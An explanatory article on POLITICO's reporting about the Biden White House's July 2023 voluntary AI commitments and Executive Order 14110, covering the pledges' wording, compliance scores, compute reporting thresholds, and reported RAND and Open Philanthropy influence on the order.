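# POLITICO's coverage of the Biden White House's AI commitments and executive order

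## POLITICO and the voluntary commitments of July 2023

President Joe Biden's administration set out its policy on artificial intelligence in three main steps. In July 2023 it obtained non-binding voluntary commitments on safety, security and trust from seven AI companies. That October, Biden signed Executive Order 14110, a much longer document with legal force. A national security memorandum on AI in defense and intelligence followed in October 2024. POLITICO, a news organization that specializes in politics and policy, reported on this work while officials were still doing it, and some of the people and groups in its stories responded publicly.

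Robert Allbritton, a banker and media executive, founded POLITICO in 2007. Its headquarters are in Arlington, Virginia, across the Potomac from Washington, and its core readers are government officials, congressional staff, lobbyists and other reporters. It also sells POLITICO Pro, a subscription service that covers about a dozen policy areas in more detail, including technology. The federal government paid about $8 million for POLITICO subscriptions in fiscal year 2024, so a story about a draft rule can reach the people who are still drafting it.

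Axel Springer, a German publisher whose other titles include Business Insider, Bild and Welt, bought POLITICO in 2021 for more than $1 billion. On December 13, 2023, after both the July pledges and the October order, it announced a content agreement with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT and one of the seven companies that had made the pledges. According to OpenAI's *Partnership with Axel Springer to deepen beneficial use of AI in journalism* (2023), ChatGPT gives users summaries of selected articles from Axel Springer's brands, including POLITICO, with attribution and links, and OpenAI also trains its models on content from those brands. Confino (2023) reported in *Sam Altman’s OpenAI agrees to pay German media giant Axel Springer* that OpenAI pays for the license.

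POLITICO's own articles appear here only through other people's accounts of them: congressional letters, stories by other newsrooms, and published replies.

### What the companies promised

On July 21, 2023, Biden hosted executives from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI at the White House. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) contains the full text of their pledges, which is about three pages long and has eight numbered items.

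Two of these concern safety. The companies promised to red-team their models, attacking or probing them to find flaws, and to work toward sharing information about risks with each other and with governments. Under security, they promised to guard unreleased model weights (the learned numbers that hold a model's abilities, which a thief could copy like any other file) and to encourage outsiders to report vulnerabilities. The remaining four pledges come under trust: watermarks or similar tools for AI-made audio and images, public reports on what each model can and cannot do, research on societal risks such as bias and loss of privacy, and the use of AI on problems like cancer and climate change.

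Some early press accounts differed from the pledge's wording. Axios' *White House gets AI firms to take safety pledge* (2023) listed text among the things that companies would mark as AI-made, but the pledge covers only audio and visual content. Caleb Withers, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, considered that limit a missed opportunity because the most powerful systems of the day mostly produced text. He made this point in CNAS's line-by-line commentary on the announcement, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

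The pledges also covered few models. Where they mention particular models, they apply only to generative ones "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and the White House gave GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and DALL-E 2 as examples of that frontier. Tim Fist, also of CNAS, pointed out that this exempted every model then on the market. The word "current" is also ambiguous. If it means July 2023, these pledges cover most later flagship models. If it means the day a model is released, they don't cover the newest model of a company that trails the leader. According to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), the White House changed the wording when eight more companies signed in September 2023. From then on, a model counted if it was more powerful than the best one its own developer had produced.

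The text contains no enforcement provisions, such as a penalty for a broken pledge, an auditor, or a date by which a company must show results. The companies said only that they intended the pledges to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. The White House itself described the pledges as "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations". Jeff Zients, Biden's chief of staff, told NPR that the administration would use "every lever that we have in the federal government" to enforce them, but added that legislation was necessary. The NPR story, which ran as Michigan Public's *The White House and big tech companies release commitments on managing AI* (2023), reported no exact outline of how officials could make a company keep its pledges. The White House could not give Axios a timeline for the companies to report on their progress or for anyone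 else to check it.

### One pledge in detail: testing before release

The testing pledge shows how much room the wording left. In the short fact sheet for the press, which AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) reproduces, the companies commit to internal and external security testing "before their release". The longer text is more specific about the content. It requires a red-teaming program, with help from independent experts, for "all major public releases of new models within scope", and it names five areas that deserve significant attention:

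- biological, chemical and radiological risks, such as help with weapons development
- cyber capabilities, such as finding and exploiting software flaws
- the effects of connecting a model to tools and other systems, including physical ones
- a model's capacity to copy itself
- societal risks, such as bias and discrimination

The pledge does not define a major release, set a minimum amount of testing, or specify who qualifies as an independent expert or who picks them. Michigan Public could give only one example of an outside test, a public event at the DEF CON hacking convention that August. (giga.law's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House* describes a separate voluntary arrangement of 2026, under which Google, Microsoft and xAI give the Commerce Department early versions of their models to evaluate.) The largest gap is that the pledge has no pass mark. The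 preamble mentions a duty to make products safe before the public gets them, but the numbered pledge is a promise to test. A company could learn that its model gives real help with a cyberattack, release it anyway, and still have kept that promise.

An outsider checking whether a signatory had tested a new model would first have to decide whether the model was in scope, probably by comparing benchmark results, because the White House gave no measure of overall power. The outsider would then need the public report that the sixth pledge requires for significant new releases. That report should include the safety evaluations and the results of adversarial testing, so a reader can look for outside testers, coverage of each of the five risk areas, and test dates earlier than the release date. Beyond that, the outsider has to rely on the company. The text lets companies withhold findings about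 dangerous capabilities when publishing them would be irresponsible, which is sensible, but an outsider can't tell a withheld result from a test that never took place. The report also might not show how long the testers had or how much access they got.

### First reactions

Almost everyone who commented agreed that the pledges were not binding, but they disagreed about whether that made the pledges worthless. Paul Scharre, executive vice president of CNAS, called them "a valuable first step" that had to lead to binding regulation. Jake Denton of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, called them "toothless" in the Daily Caller News Foundation's *White House Announces Artificial Intelligence Vows From Big Tech* and predicted that "everything will continue on essentially as normal". Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, said in the same story that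 the pledges were a good place to start but would at best buy time for lawmakers and industry to agree on which rules needed the force of law. These judgments are closer than they sound, because Scharre's praise depended on regulation following the pledges.

Advocacy groups mostly welcomed the commitments and asked for more. Caitriona Fitzgerald of the Electronic Privacy Information Center wrote that voluntary commitments "are not enough when it comes to Big Tech" (EPIC, *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies*, 2023). The Associated Press story *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (O'Brien and Miller, 2023) quoted James Steyer, who runs the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, as saying that many tech companies "do not actually walk the walk" on voluntary pledges. The story left out the opening of his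 full statement, which commends the White House (Common Sense Media, *Statement on White House Commitment to Managing the Risks*, 2023). The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks from AI, called the pledges "timely and technically well-informed" while noting that they were non-binding.

Some critics focused on the content of the commitments rather than their enforcement. According to the fact sheet, companies should release model weights only when they intend to and after considering the security risks. Scharre called this "a gaping hole", because anyone who has the weights can remove a model's safeguards. Meta had released its Llama 2 model the week before, and he noted that an uncensored version of one variant appeared online within a day. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and founder of the education company DeepLearning.AI, wrote in The Batch's *ChatGPT Performance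 Drifts, Apple Grapples With Generative AI* that most of the points were vague enough for both sides to declare success without doing much new. A White House official had told reporters that in some cases the pledges would change what companies did, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Meta and other tech firms sign onto White House AI commitments*.

Critics also questioned the companies' influence over the commitments. Ifeoma Ajunwa, a law professor at Emory University, told NPR that people with a financial stake in AI should join the conversation but not lead it. Victor Menaldo, a political economist at the University of Washington, argued that established firms like such agreements because they can shape the rules before newcomers have a say. The companies' statements did little to ease that concern. Nick Clegg of Meta called the pledges a model for other governments. Brad Smith, Microsoft's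 president, went further than the White House and endorsed a "licensing regime for highly capable models", the kind of rule that smaller competitors feared they could not afford. Charles Sauer of the Market Institute, by contrast, thought the government was strong-arming the companies.

No independent account of POLITICO's own coverage of the July announcement appears to exist.

### How far the companies kept the pledges

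The best evidence on compliance comes from Wang and colleagues, four researchers at Brown, Harvard and Stanford. They scored 16 companies: the original seven, the eight that signed in September 2023 (Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI), and Apple, which signed in July 2024. They broke the eight pledges into 30 yes-or-no questions, using the White House's phrases, and looked for answers in documents each company had published by December 31, 2024. They did not count press reports, leaks or outside analyses. Two of the researchers independently answered every question for every company. They agreed on 363 of the 480 answers and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

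The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, or 25 of the 30 questions, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cutoff. The original seven companies averaged 69% and the September group 45%. Scores also varied widely between pledges.

| Pledge | Questions | Average score |
|---|---|---|
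| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% |
| Information sharing | 4 | 53% |
| Protecting model weights | 3 | 17% or 23% |
| Outside reporting of vulnerabilities | 2 | 34% |
| Marking AI-made audio and images | 4 | 92% |
| Public reporting | 7 | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | 4 | 55% |
| AI for society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |

The two figures for model weights, 17% and 23%, differ because Wang and colleagues scored Palantir, a data-analysis company, inconsistently. They name it among 11 companies with no points on that pledge, which produces the lower figure, but give it all three points in their detailed score sheet, which produces the higher one. The overall average is about 53% either way. The 92% for marking AI-made content is somewhat inflated because companies that make no audio or image models received all four points automatically. Anthropic got four of its 24 points this way. Among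 the eight companies that do make such models, the average was 84%, still the highest for any pledge.

Seven companies had published adequate evidence of internal red-teaming, and eight had done so for external red-teaming. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for covering all the risk areas on the White House's list. Amazon described several rounds of red-teaming, but the researchers found no evidence that it had tested for self-replication or for the effects of tool use.

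A zero in this scheme means that the researchers did not find sufficient public evidence, and a company can keep a promise without publishing anything about it. Adobe ran internal red-teaming on Firefly, its image generator, but scored zero because its documents did not make clear which risks the testers had looked for. Some silence about how companies protect model weights is reasonable, since a detailed account of their defenses would help a thief. Silence about red-teaming is harder to excuse, because the companies had promised to disclose their testing procedures in their public reports. But the researchers scored each company's flagship model, which was not necessarily powerful enough to be covered by the July commitments.

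The scoring was also stricter than the pledge in at least one place. The companies promised either to set up bounties or prizes for people who report weaknesses, or to add AI systems to their existing bug bounty programs. Wang and colleagues scored these as two separate questions, so five companies that had done only one got half marks. Accepting either would raise the average on that pledge from 34% to 50%.

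Other scores may be too generous. A yes means that a company's documents describe a practice, but the researchers could not inspect the practice itself. They also gave credit for a constructive step even where other conduct conflicted with it. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organizations, although the researchers noted that end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation.

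On the first anniversary of the pledges, Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review asked the original seven companies how they had met each one, and all but Inflection answered. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, she found progress on red-teaming, watermarks and safety research, but less on information sharing, outside reporting of vulnerabilities and public reporting. Her evidence, like theirs, came largely from the companies. The 2025 scores have no baseline from before July 2023, so they cannot show whether the pledges changed what the companies did, which Ng doubted.

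## The leaked draft and Executive Order 14110

Three months after the companies made their pledges, the administration turned part of them into a legal duty. Reporters had many of the details before Biden signed the order. On Wednesday, October 25, 2023, The Washington Post reported that the order would require advanced AI models to undergo assessments before federal workers could use them, and would ease immigration for highly skilled workers. Reuters repeated this the next day in *White House to unveil AI executive order on Monday* (2023). By the weekend, POLITICO, Bloomberg Government and Axios had reported on a draft of the order.

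### What each outlet took from the draft

POLITICO's story on the draft ran on Friday, October 27. Its main point, according to *Biden to deploy federal agencies to monitor the risks of AI*, a Reuters brief based on it, was that Biden would use numerous federal agencies to monitor the risks of AI and develop new uses for it while attempting to protect workers. No independent account appears to describe the story in more detail.

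Bloomberg had a 111-page copy of the draft dated October 23. Bloomberg Law's *Biden AI Order Empowers Agencies to Hit Wide-Ranging Risks* (2023) emphasized the buying power of the federal government, a top customer of Microsoft and Amazon. In Bloomberg's account, the draft used that power to change the companies' AI products by requiring developers of powerful systems to report how they train and test them.

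Axios saw a draft with the same date and led its coverage with civil rights. According to Axios' *Draft AI executive order features civil rights, immigration*, the Labor Department would publish guidance for contractors on discrimination in AI-assisted hiring, and the housing department would do the same for tenant screening. The draft also called for easier immigration for AI experts, which could include overhauling the H-1B visa for skilled workers.

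Most of these points survived in the final order. Its official text, the Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), contains the exact passage on "careful oversight" and "rigorous regulation" that Axios had quoted. *What's in Biden's Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence?* (Dougall and Ostrowski, 2024) explained that Section 5.1 told two departments to speed up visas for AI workers and modernize immigration pathways. POLITICO's description of the order, which Reuters paraphrased as "attempting to protect workers", was also about right. The order set out principles on job quality and surveillance, but Semafor reported that the Labor Department and the White House's economists had to study AI's effects on jobs and develop ways to support affected workers.

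Two descriptions fit the signed text less well. Bloomberg tied the reporting duty to federal purchasing, but in the signed order it rests on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents powers over private industry for national defense. The duty applies even to developers that sell nothing to the government. Axios wrote that models above a certain amount of computing power would be "considered malicious" until the Commerce Secretary set technical conditions. The signed order treats such a model only as having "potential capabilities that could be used in malicious cyber-enabled activity", and American cloud companies must report foreign customers who train one. The draft may have used harsher wording, but Axios more likely dropped the qualifier.

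### Who had to report, and what

Section 4.2 gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from AI developers and from owners of large computing clusters.

The developers are companies building, or showing an intent to build, a "dual-use foundation model". The order defines this as a broadly trained model that has at least tens of billions of parameters (its adjustable numbers) and works in many contexts. The model must also perform well, or be easy to modify to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order's examples of such tasks are helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and escaping human control through deception. A model with safeguards against such uses still counts. Scharre explained in CNAS's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and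 Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023) that this is because a few hundred dollars of further training can often remove the safeguards from a foundation model that may have cost tens of millions of dollars to train.

These companies had to report on:

- current and planned training, including how they protect it from sophisticated attackers
- who owns and holds the model's weights, and how they protect them
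- the results of red-team tests, and what the company has done to meet safety objectives

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, had 270 days to write guidance on red-teaming. Until it did, companies had to report any red-teaming results they had on largely the same risks as in the July testing pledge, such as biological weapons and self-replication. They did not have to report results on societal risks such as bias.

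Cluster owners had to report only the cluster's existence, location and computing power. This duty applied to individuals and organizations of any kind, as well as companies.

The reports went to the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which set out its legal reasoning in a proposed rule, Federal Register (2024). The Defense Production Act lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", including for studies of whether American industry can support national defense. The bureau argued that makers of military equipment, surveillance devices and cybersecurity software already use AI, so the government needs to know who is building the most capable models, how reliable they are and how well their developers protect them. It first used this power on January 26, 2024, two days before the deadline, when it sent a mandatory survey to companies it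 had identified as likely developers. The September 2024 proposal would have replaced the one-time survey with quarterly reports that also covered plans for the following six months.

These provisions gave the government information but no veto. Like the July pledge, the order set no minimum safety standard for companies to meet. Scharre pointed out that companies did not need approval to release a model, and that the order did not address what would happen if officials judged a company's safety measures inadequate.

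Some signing-day coverage made the reporting duty sound stronger than it was. Semafor wrote that companies would have to share the results of "third-party safety tests", and Axios (2023) that they would have to share test results before making models public. The provision doesn't require third-party testing or reporting before release. It requires reports "on an ongoing basis", and until NIST finished its guidance it covered whatever red-teaming a company had chosen to do, so a company that had done none would have had no results to send. Axios also reported that the White House had not told industry in advance that it would use the Defense Production Act.

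### The thresholds and the arithmetic

The definition of a dual-use foundation model depends on what the model can do, and a developer may not know that until training is over. The order told the Commerce Secretary to set technical conditions that would determine who had to report. In the meantime, it applied these thresholds:

- for a model, more than 10^26 operations in training
- for a model trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, more than 10^23 operations
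- for a cluster, a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second, in a single data center whose machines are linked at more than 100 gigabits per second

An operation is one step of arithmetic, such as a multiplication, and 10^26 is a 1 followed by 26 zeros. Chips that train a model together must constantly exchange results, so the networking condition separates machines that can do this from unrelated servers in the same building. The bureau's 2024 proposal kept the figures of 10^26 and 10^20 but raised the networking threshold to 300 gigabits per second, according to the law firm Akin Gump's summary, *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters*.

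The model and cluster thresholds fit together. Training time is the total number of operations divided by the number that the cluster actually performs each second:

time = total operations ÷ (maximum operations per second × share of capacity in use)

At full use, a cluster exactly at the threshold would take 10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days, to perform 10^26 operations. Real training runs fall well short of full use, partly because chips wait for data from one another. At 40% use, the same run would take about 29 days. In CNAS's commentary, Fist assumed 30% use and got about 40 days. He estimated that such a cluster would contain about 50,000 of the best chips available in 2023, roughly three times the capacity OpenAI probably used for GPT-4. At full use, the same cluster could reach the biological threshold in 1,000 seconds, or less than 17 minutes, so a far smaller system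 could train a reportable biology model.

A developer could also pass 10^26 operations on a cluster too small to report. A cluster with half the threshold capacity, running at 40% utilization, would take about 58 days. An American developer would still have to report the model, but a cloud company would have to report a foreign customer's run only if both the model and the cluster were above their thresholds. As Fist noted, a foreign customer could avoid a report by renting a smaller cluster and waiting longer. He put American companies' share of the cloud market at 70% or more, so the rule would still have reached many foreign developers who wanted to train quickly.

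### Why computation, and what it misses

Computation is a convenient trigger because a developer can estimate it before training starts. It also roughly tracks ability. *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), by Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI models, calls training computation a useful proxy for capability because models trained with more of it tend to score higher on benchmarks.

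Officials said they had chosen the threshold of 10^26 operations to cover future systems and no existing ones. According to leaked information that Scharre cited, OpenAI had used about 2 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4, a fifth of the threshold. He added that the computation used to train large models was doubling about every 10 months, so developers might reach the threshold soon. At that rate, a fivefold increase from GPT-4's release in March 2023 would take about 23 months, until February 2025. xAI released Grok-3 that month, the first model in Epoch AI's data with an estimate above 10^26. President Trump had revoked the order the month before. On these estimates, no publicly released model crossed the main threshold while the order was in force, although companies still had to report plans to train one.

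The number has grown since then. In May 2025, Epoch AI expected only a few models above 10^26 that year. Its median projection was about 10 by 2026, about 30 by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80, and more than 200 by 2030. These projections cover only notable models, so a full count could be higher. Epoch AI has also identified 33 publicly disclosed models at or above 10^25, a tenth of the order's threshold. A fixed threshold that covered no models in 2023 would eventually have required reports on many, including ones well behind the leaders. The order allowed for this by requiring the Commerce Secretary to update the technical conditions regularly.

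Updating the threshold would not fix all its problems. Better training methods can produce the same ability with fewer operations, so a dangerous model may fall below the threshold. Developers can also improve an existing model with relatively little extra training. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 this way, starting from its earlier V3, and Epoch AI counts the two as one model. Training totals also exclude the computation a model uses while answering, which can matter a great deal for hard problems.

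Specialized models are another gap, and the lower biological threshold was an attempt to close it. Fist thought it made "a lot of sense" and cited a paper in which researchers took a system built to find therapeutic drugs and, in effect, ran it in reverse. But the order set no equivalent threshold for other specialized fields. In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, written for the think tank Center for Data Innovation, Omaar (2024) objected to using computing thresholds as the trigger at all. The stronger argument for thresholds is the modest one that they are an easy way to decide whose models deserve a closer look, provided that someone then examines those models.

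### POLITICO's analysis and the first year

POLITICO published an analysis called "The politics of Biden's vast new AI order" on October 30, 2023, the day Biden signed the order. Political Wire's *The Politics of Biden's New AI Order* (2023) quoted two sentences from it. POLITICO reported that both the tech industry and its critics immediately supported the order, which it called a 111-page "laundry list". It also argued that the order's scale suggested an effort "to paper over the growing tension between Washington's rival AI factions", some of them influential in the Democratic Party.

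The White House explained the order's breadth differently. A senior official told reporters that AI policy was like a decathlon, and that the administration could not choose safety, equity or privacy and leave out the rest. Both explanations could be true. As the three stories about the draft had already shown, the order contained something for most of the groups that had lobbied for one, but its length alone is weak evidence of a motive.

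In POLITICO's analysis, Daniel Ho noted that Washington had struggled to carry out earlier executive orders on AI, according to *The politics of Biden's vast new AI order*, Stanford Law School's short notice of the article. Ho, a Stanford law professor and associate director of the university's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), had checked with two co-authors what agencies did under two earlier AI orders and a 2020 law. Stanford HAI's *Implementation Challenges to Three Pillars of America's AI Strategy* (2022) reports that they could publicly verify fewer than 40% of the requirements as implemented. Of the agencies they examined, 88% had failed to provide the required plans identifying their authority to regulate AI.

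The new order set much tighter deadlines. The headline of Boak and O'Brien's (2023) Associated Press story, *Biden signing new AI order*, included the quotation "We can't move at a normal government pace". A year later, the White House reported in *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024) that agencies had completed every action due in that time, "more than one hundred in all", on schedule. If that is accurate, it was a complete break with the record Ho had described.

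Ho and his colleagues had already checked an early part of this record. In January 2024 the White House said that agencies had completed all 21 requirements due in the first 90 days. Stanford HAI's *Transparency of AI EO Implementation* (2024) confirmed 11 of them as fully implemented and 8 as in progress, and found no conclusive evidence for the other 2. The success rate was 100% by the government's count, 90% if partial progress counts, and 52% if only verified completion does. Some of the difference reflects justified secrecy, such as over assessments of weaknesses in critical infrastructure. But that doesn't explain why the researchers could find nothing beyond the White House's own fact sheet to show that the Transportation Department had set up a promised working group on AI.

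Nobody appears to have checked the one-year total in the same way. Stanford HAI last updated the status column of its line-by-line tracker in June 2024, four months before the White House announced that total.

A narrower comparison suggests that agency compliance improved. Stanford HAI's *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* (2025), which Ho co-wrote, found that only 12% of the agencies covered by a 2019 order had published the AI plans it required. Under a 2024 budget-office memo on agencies' own use of AI, 30 of 35 large agencies (86%) had filed the equivalent document or a statement about their AI use by October 20, 2024, though only 22 met the original deadline. The comparison somewhat overstates the improvement because the 86% covers only large agencies, which have more staff for such work. But the gap is too wide for that to explain all of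 it, and the comparison comes from a researcher who had been publicly skeptical.

The section 4.2 reports are harder to judge. The White House said companies had told the Commerce Department about their red-team results, training plans and large computing clusters. Commerce did not reveal what the companies had sent, so in February 2024 Ho and his colleagues could only mark the requirement as in progress.

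## POLITICO's reports on who influenced the order

Brendan Bordelon, who wrote POLITICO's signing-day analysis, covers the tech industry's influence in Washington. Between October 2023 and February 2024 he published a series of stories about who was paying for AI policy advice there. Much of the series concerned effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to decide how to do the most good. Part of the movement prioritizes catastrophic risks from AI. The movement's main funder in this field was Open Philanthropy. Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, finance the organization, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025.

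The main stories in the series were:

- October 13, 2023: "How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington"
- October 30: "The politics of Biden's vast new AI order"
- December 3: "Key Congress staffers in AI debate are funded by tech giants…" (the giants in the full title are Google and Microsoft)
- December 16: "Think tank tied to tech billionaires played key role in Biden's AI order"
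- December 26: "Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank"
- December 30: "When Silicon Valley's AI warriors came to Washington"
- February 23, 2024: "AI doomsayers funded by billionaires ramp up lobbying"

Other newsrooms and members of Congress focused mostly on two of these reports, the October 13 story on fellowships and the December 16 story on the think tank RAND.

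### The Horizon fellows

The October story was about the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that trains technology specialists and places them in government offices and think tanks for a year or two. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) summarized it in Fortune four days later. POLITICO had reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows. Three worked for Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the senators helping majority leader Chuck Schumer with AI legislation. A fourth, in Senator Richard Blumenthal's office, had come straight from OpenAI. Others worked at the Defense, State and Homeland Security departments and for two congressional committees developing AI rules.

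The arrangement is legal under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, which lets nonprofits pay fellows who work in Congress or federal agencies. But many of POLITICO's sources called it a conflict of interest, and critics feared that the network's focus on long-term risks would distract Congress from rules that would restrain tech companies sooner.

Lazzaro wrote that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence". This overstates the secrecy, because Open Philanthropy's website lists a January 2022 grant of $2,869,940 for the fellowship that became Horizon's.

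Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, answered the criticism in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). He said Horizon takes no policy positions, lets fellows and their host offices decide what to work on, and refuses money from donors who want to influence specific policy outcomes. Fellows get about 10 weeks of part-time training and then look for a host that wants them. Some have worked on subjects far from AI catastrophe, including one who helped run the health department's program for free COVID tests and masks.

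Horizon's financial independence is harder to establish. Zwetsloot said the plan was for Open Philanthropy to be one of several funders. But the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, published in November 2025, reported that Good Ventures, another Moskovitz and Tuna nonprofit, gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023. That is more than four times the $2.66 million Horizon spent in its first year as an independent organization, and a donor that large can have influence without giving instructions.

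The placements look less partisan than the funding. The Washington Examiner counted nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. It also noted that some fellows had published essays criticizing apocalyptic arguments about AI.

Little of this bears on Executive Order 14110. Most of the offices that Lazzaro listed were in Congress, which did not write the order. The Examiner adds the Commerce Department and the White House as hosts, but neither Lazzaro nor the Examiner identifies a fellow who worked on the order.

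### RAND's part in the drafting

The December story was about the order itself. RAND is a nonprofit research organization that manages four federally funded research centers and has advised the government on national security for decades. Its chief executive, Jason Matheny, worked in the Biden White House until June 2022. Accounts of the story tend to treat three separate claims as one: that RAND helped to draft the order, that RAND's funding shaped its advice, and that the resulting rules favor large AI companies. The evidence for the first claim is much stronger than the evidence for the other two.

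The fullest independent account of what POLITICO reported comes from a critic of the order, Ted Cruz (2024), then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee. In a letter to Matheny dated September 13, 2024, Cruz wrote that POLITICO had reported that RAND's senior information scientist and other staff gave the White House "substantial" written drafts. By his account, they were particularly involved in section 4, which contains the reporting rules. Cruz quotes only the word "substantial" and does not say who used it.

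RAND does not deny contributing. According to Cruz's letter, a RAND spokesperson described the work as initial recommendations for some provisions. In September 2025, Fox News' *Meet the ex-Biden appointee who could be major force* quoted RAND as saying that Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order, but that its researchers "did provide technical expertise and analysis" when policymakers asked for it. Neither statement, as reported, settles whether RAND wrote any of the order's text.

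The Washington Examiner reported that Matheny had also told RAND staff in October 2023 that the organization's analyses had "informed" a key executive action expected the following week. Cruz wrote that Matheny had "openly admitted" that RAND assisted in drafting the order, which overstates this remark if it is the one Cruz meant.

Cruz treated the phrase "initial recommendations" as an attempt to play down RAND's role. An AI researcher whom POLITICO interviewed took the opposite view. According to Liberty Nation, a conservative site, the researcher said that RAND would have been giving technical assistance if it had only helped officials write down their own priorities, but that recommending key provisions in the first place made it an "influence operation". The distinction is useful because a drafter may only be choosing words for a policy that someone else has already chosen.

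### What RAND asked for and what the order required

Comparing RAND's public proposals with the order is a more direct test. Jeff Alstott, a senior information scientist at RAND and a former White House official, testified to a Senate subcommittee on September 19, 2023, six weeks before Biden signed the order. *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (Alstott, 2023) contains his six recommendations. Cruz wrote that the order "captures all six". Four deal directly with AI, and the order's text in the Federal Register differs from each of those four.

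| Alstott's recommendation | Sections 4.1 and 4.2 of the order |
|---|---|
| Owners of very large computing clusters, such as those with over 10,000 advanced chips, report them, secure them, and check who is running very large computations | Owners report clusters above 10^20 operations per second, with no duty to secure them. Customer checks cover only foreigners |
| Developers protect powerful models from theft and leaks, perhaps starting at 10^26 training operations | Developers above 10^26 operations report what protection they have |
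| Independent assessors review powerful models before training, during it and before release, and unsafe models can wait until developers fix them | Developers report the results of their own red-teaming |
| A safe harbor lets companies and agencies share safety problems | No safe harbor |

The other two recommendations were about gene synthesis, which means making custom DNA. Alstott wanted sellers to verify their customers and screen orders for material that could cause disease. Regardless of how the executive order handled those two, Cruz's claim is wrong about the third recommendation, independent assessment. Alstott compared it to the Federal Aviation Administration's review of rocket launches, but the executive order gave no official the power to delay a model.

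The thresholds are mixed evidence of RAND's influence. Both documents use the figure of 10^26, which makes RAND's influence on this provision quite likely but doesn't prove it, since two documents from the same autumn could have taken the number from a common source. The order was looser than Alstott's proposal on clusters. Its cutoff was five times as high as Alstott's example, if a cluster at the order's threshold needed about 50,000 of the best chips of 2023, as Fist estimated.

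RAND contributed to the order, probably in writing, and the White House left out the strictest parts of what its researcher had publicly recommended. The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington* overstated RAND's influence by calling the whole order "heavily shaped" by RAND. POLITICO's report, as Cruz relays it, was mainly about one section of an order that also covered immigration, civil rights, jobs and federal purchasing.

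### Funding and advice

Open Philanthropy gave RAND about $16 million in 2023 for work on AI risk, according to Cruz. Liberty Nation, which also drew on POLITICO's story, put the year's total at $15 million. People at RAND also had ties to AI companies. Cruz's letter notes that Matheny was one of five members of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company. Tasha McCauley, an adjunct at RAND, had sat on OpenAI's board until November 2023. Cruz also wrongly called Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm of these AI companies". Its money comes from Moskovitz and Tuna, and it committed $30 million to OpenAI in 2017.

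Moskovitz was a major investor in Anthropic's first fundraising round in 2021, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). He moved the stake, by then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity in 2025 to avoid the appearance of a conflict. So when RAND was advising the White House, the main donor behind its AI grants had money in a company that the order would regulate, which is a conflict of interest whether or not anybody acted on it.

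RAND's answer is its general policy, which, according to a footnote to Alstott's testimony, is to screen projects for conflicts, require staff to disclose them, and name the funders of its published research. The footnote also states that testimony is not a research publication, and the testimony names no funder for Alstott's work on AI. The rule on published research presumably wouldn't cover drafts sent privately to the White House either.

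To show that the grants changed RAND's advice, a critic would need evidence such as a grant condition, a message from the donor, or a recommendation that shifted after the money arrived. Cruz's letter contains none of these. A simpler explanation for the agreement between donor and recipient is that donors choose people who already share their views. Matheny held his views well before the 2023 grants. Fox News reported that in 2017 he told an effective altruism conference that government jobs were "low-hanging fruit" and that even fairly junior ones could bring great influence. RAND's spokesperson replied that Matheny wants to encourage talented young people to enter public service, and that RAND does not approach AI mainly as an existential threat.

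The money can still matter under this explanation, because a grant can pay for more researchers who hold a view, and more time to present it to officials, without changing anyone's mind. Open Philanthropy has continued its support. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)* records a gift of $2.5 million in May 2025 for Matheny to spend at his discretion. He put part of it into training people for technology policy and part into research for policymakers. A discretionary gift gives the donor less control over each project, but it also shows a good deal of confidence in how the recipient will use it.

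### Whom the rules favor

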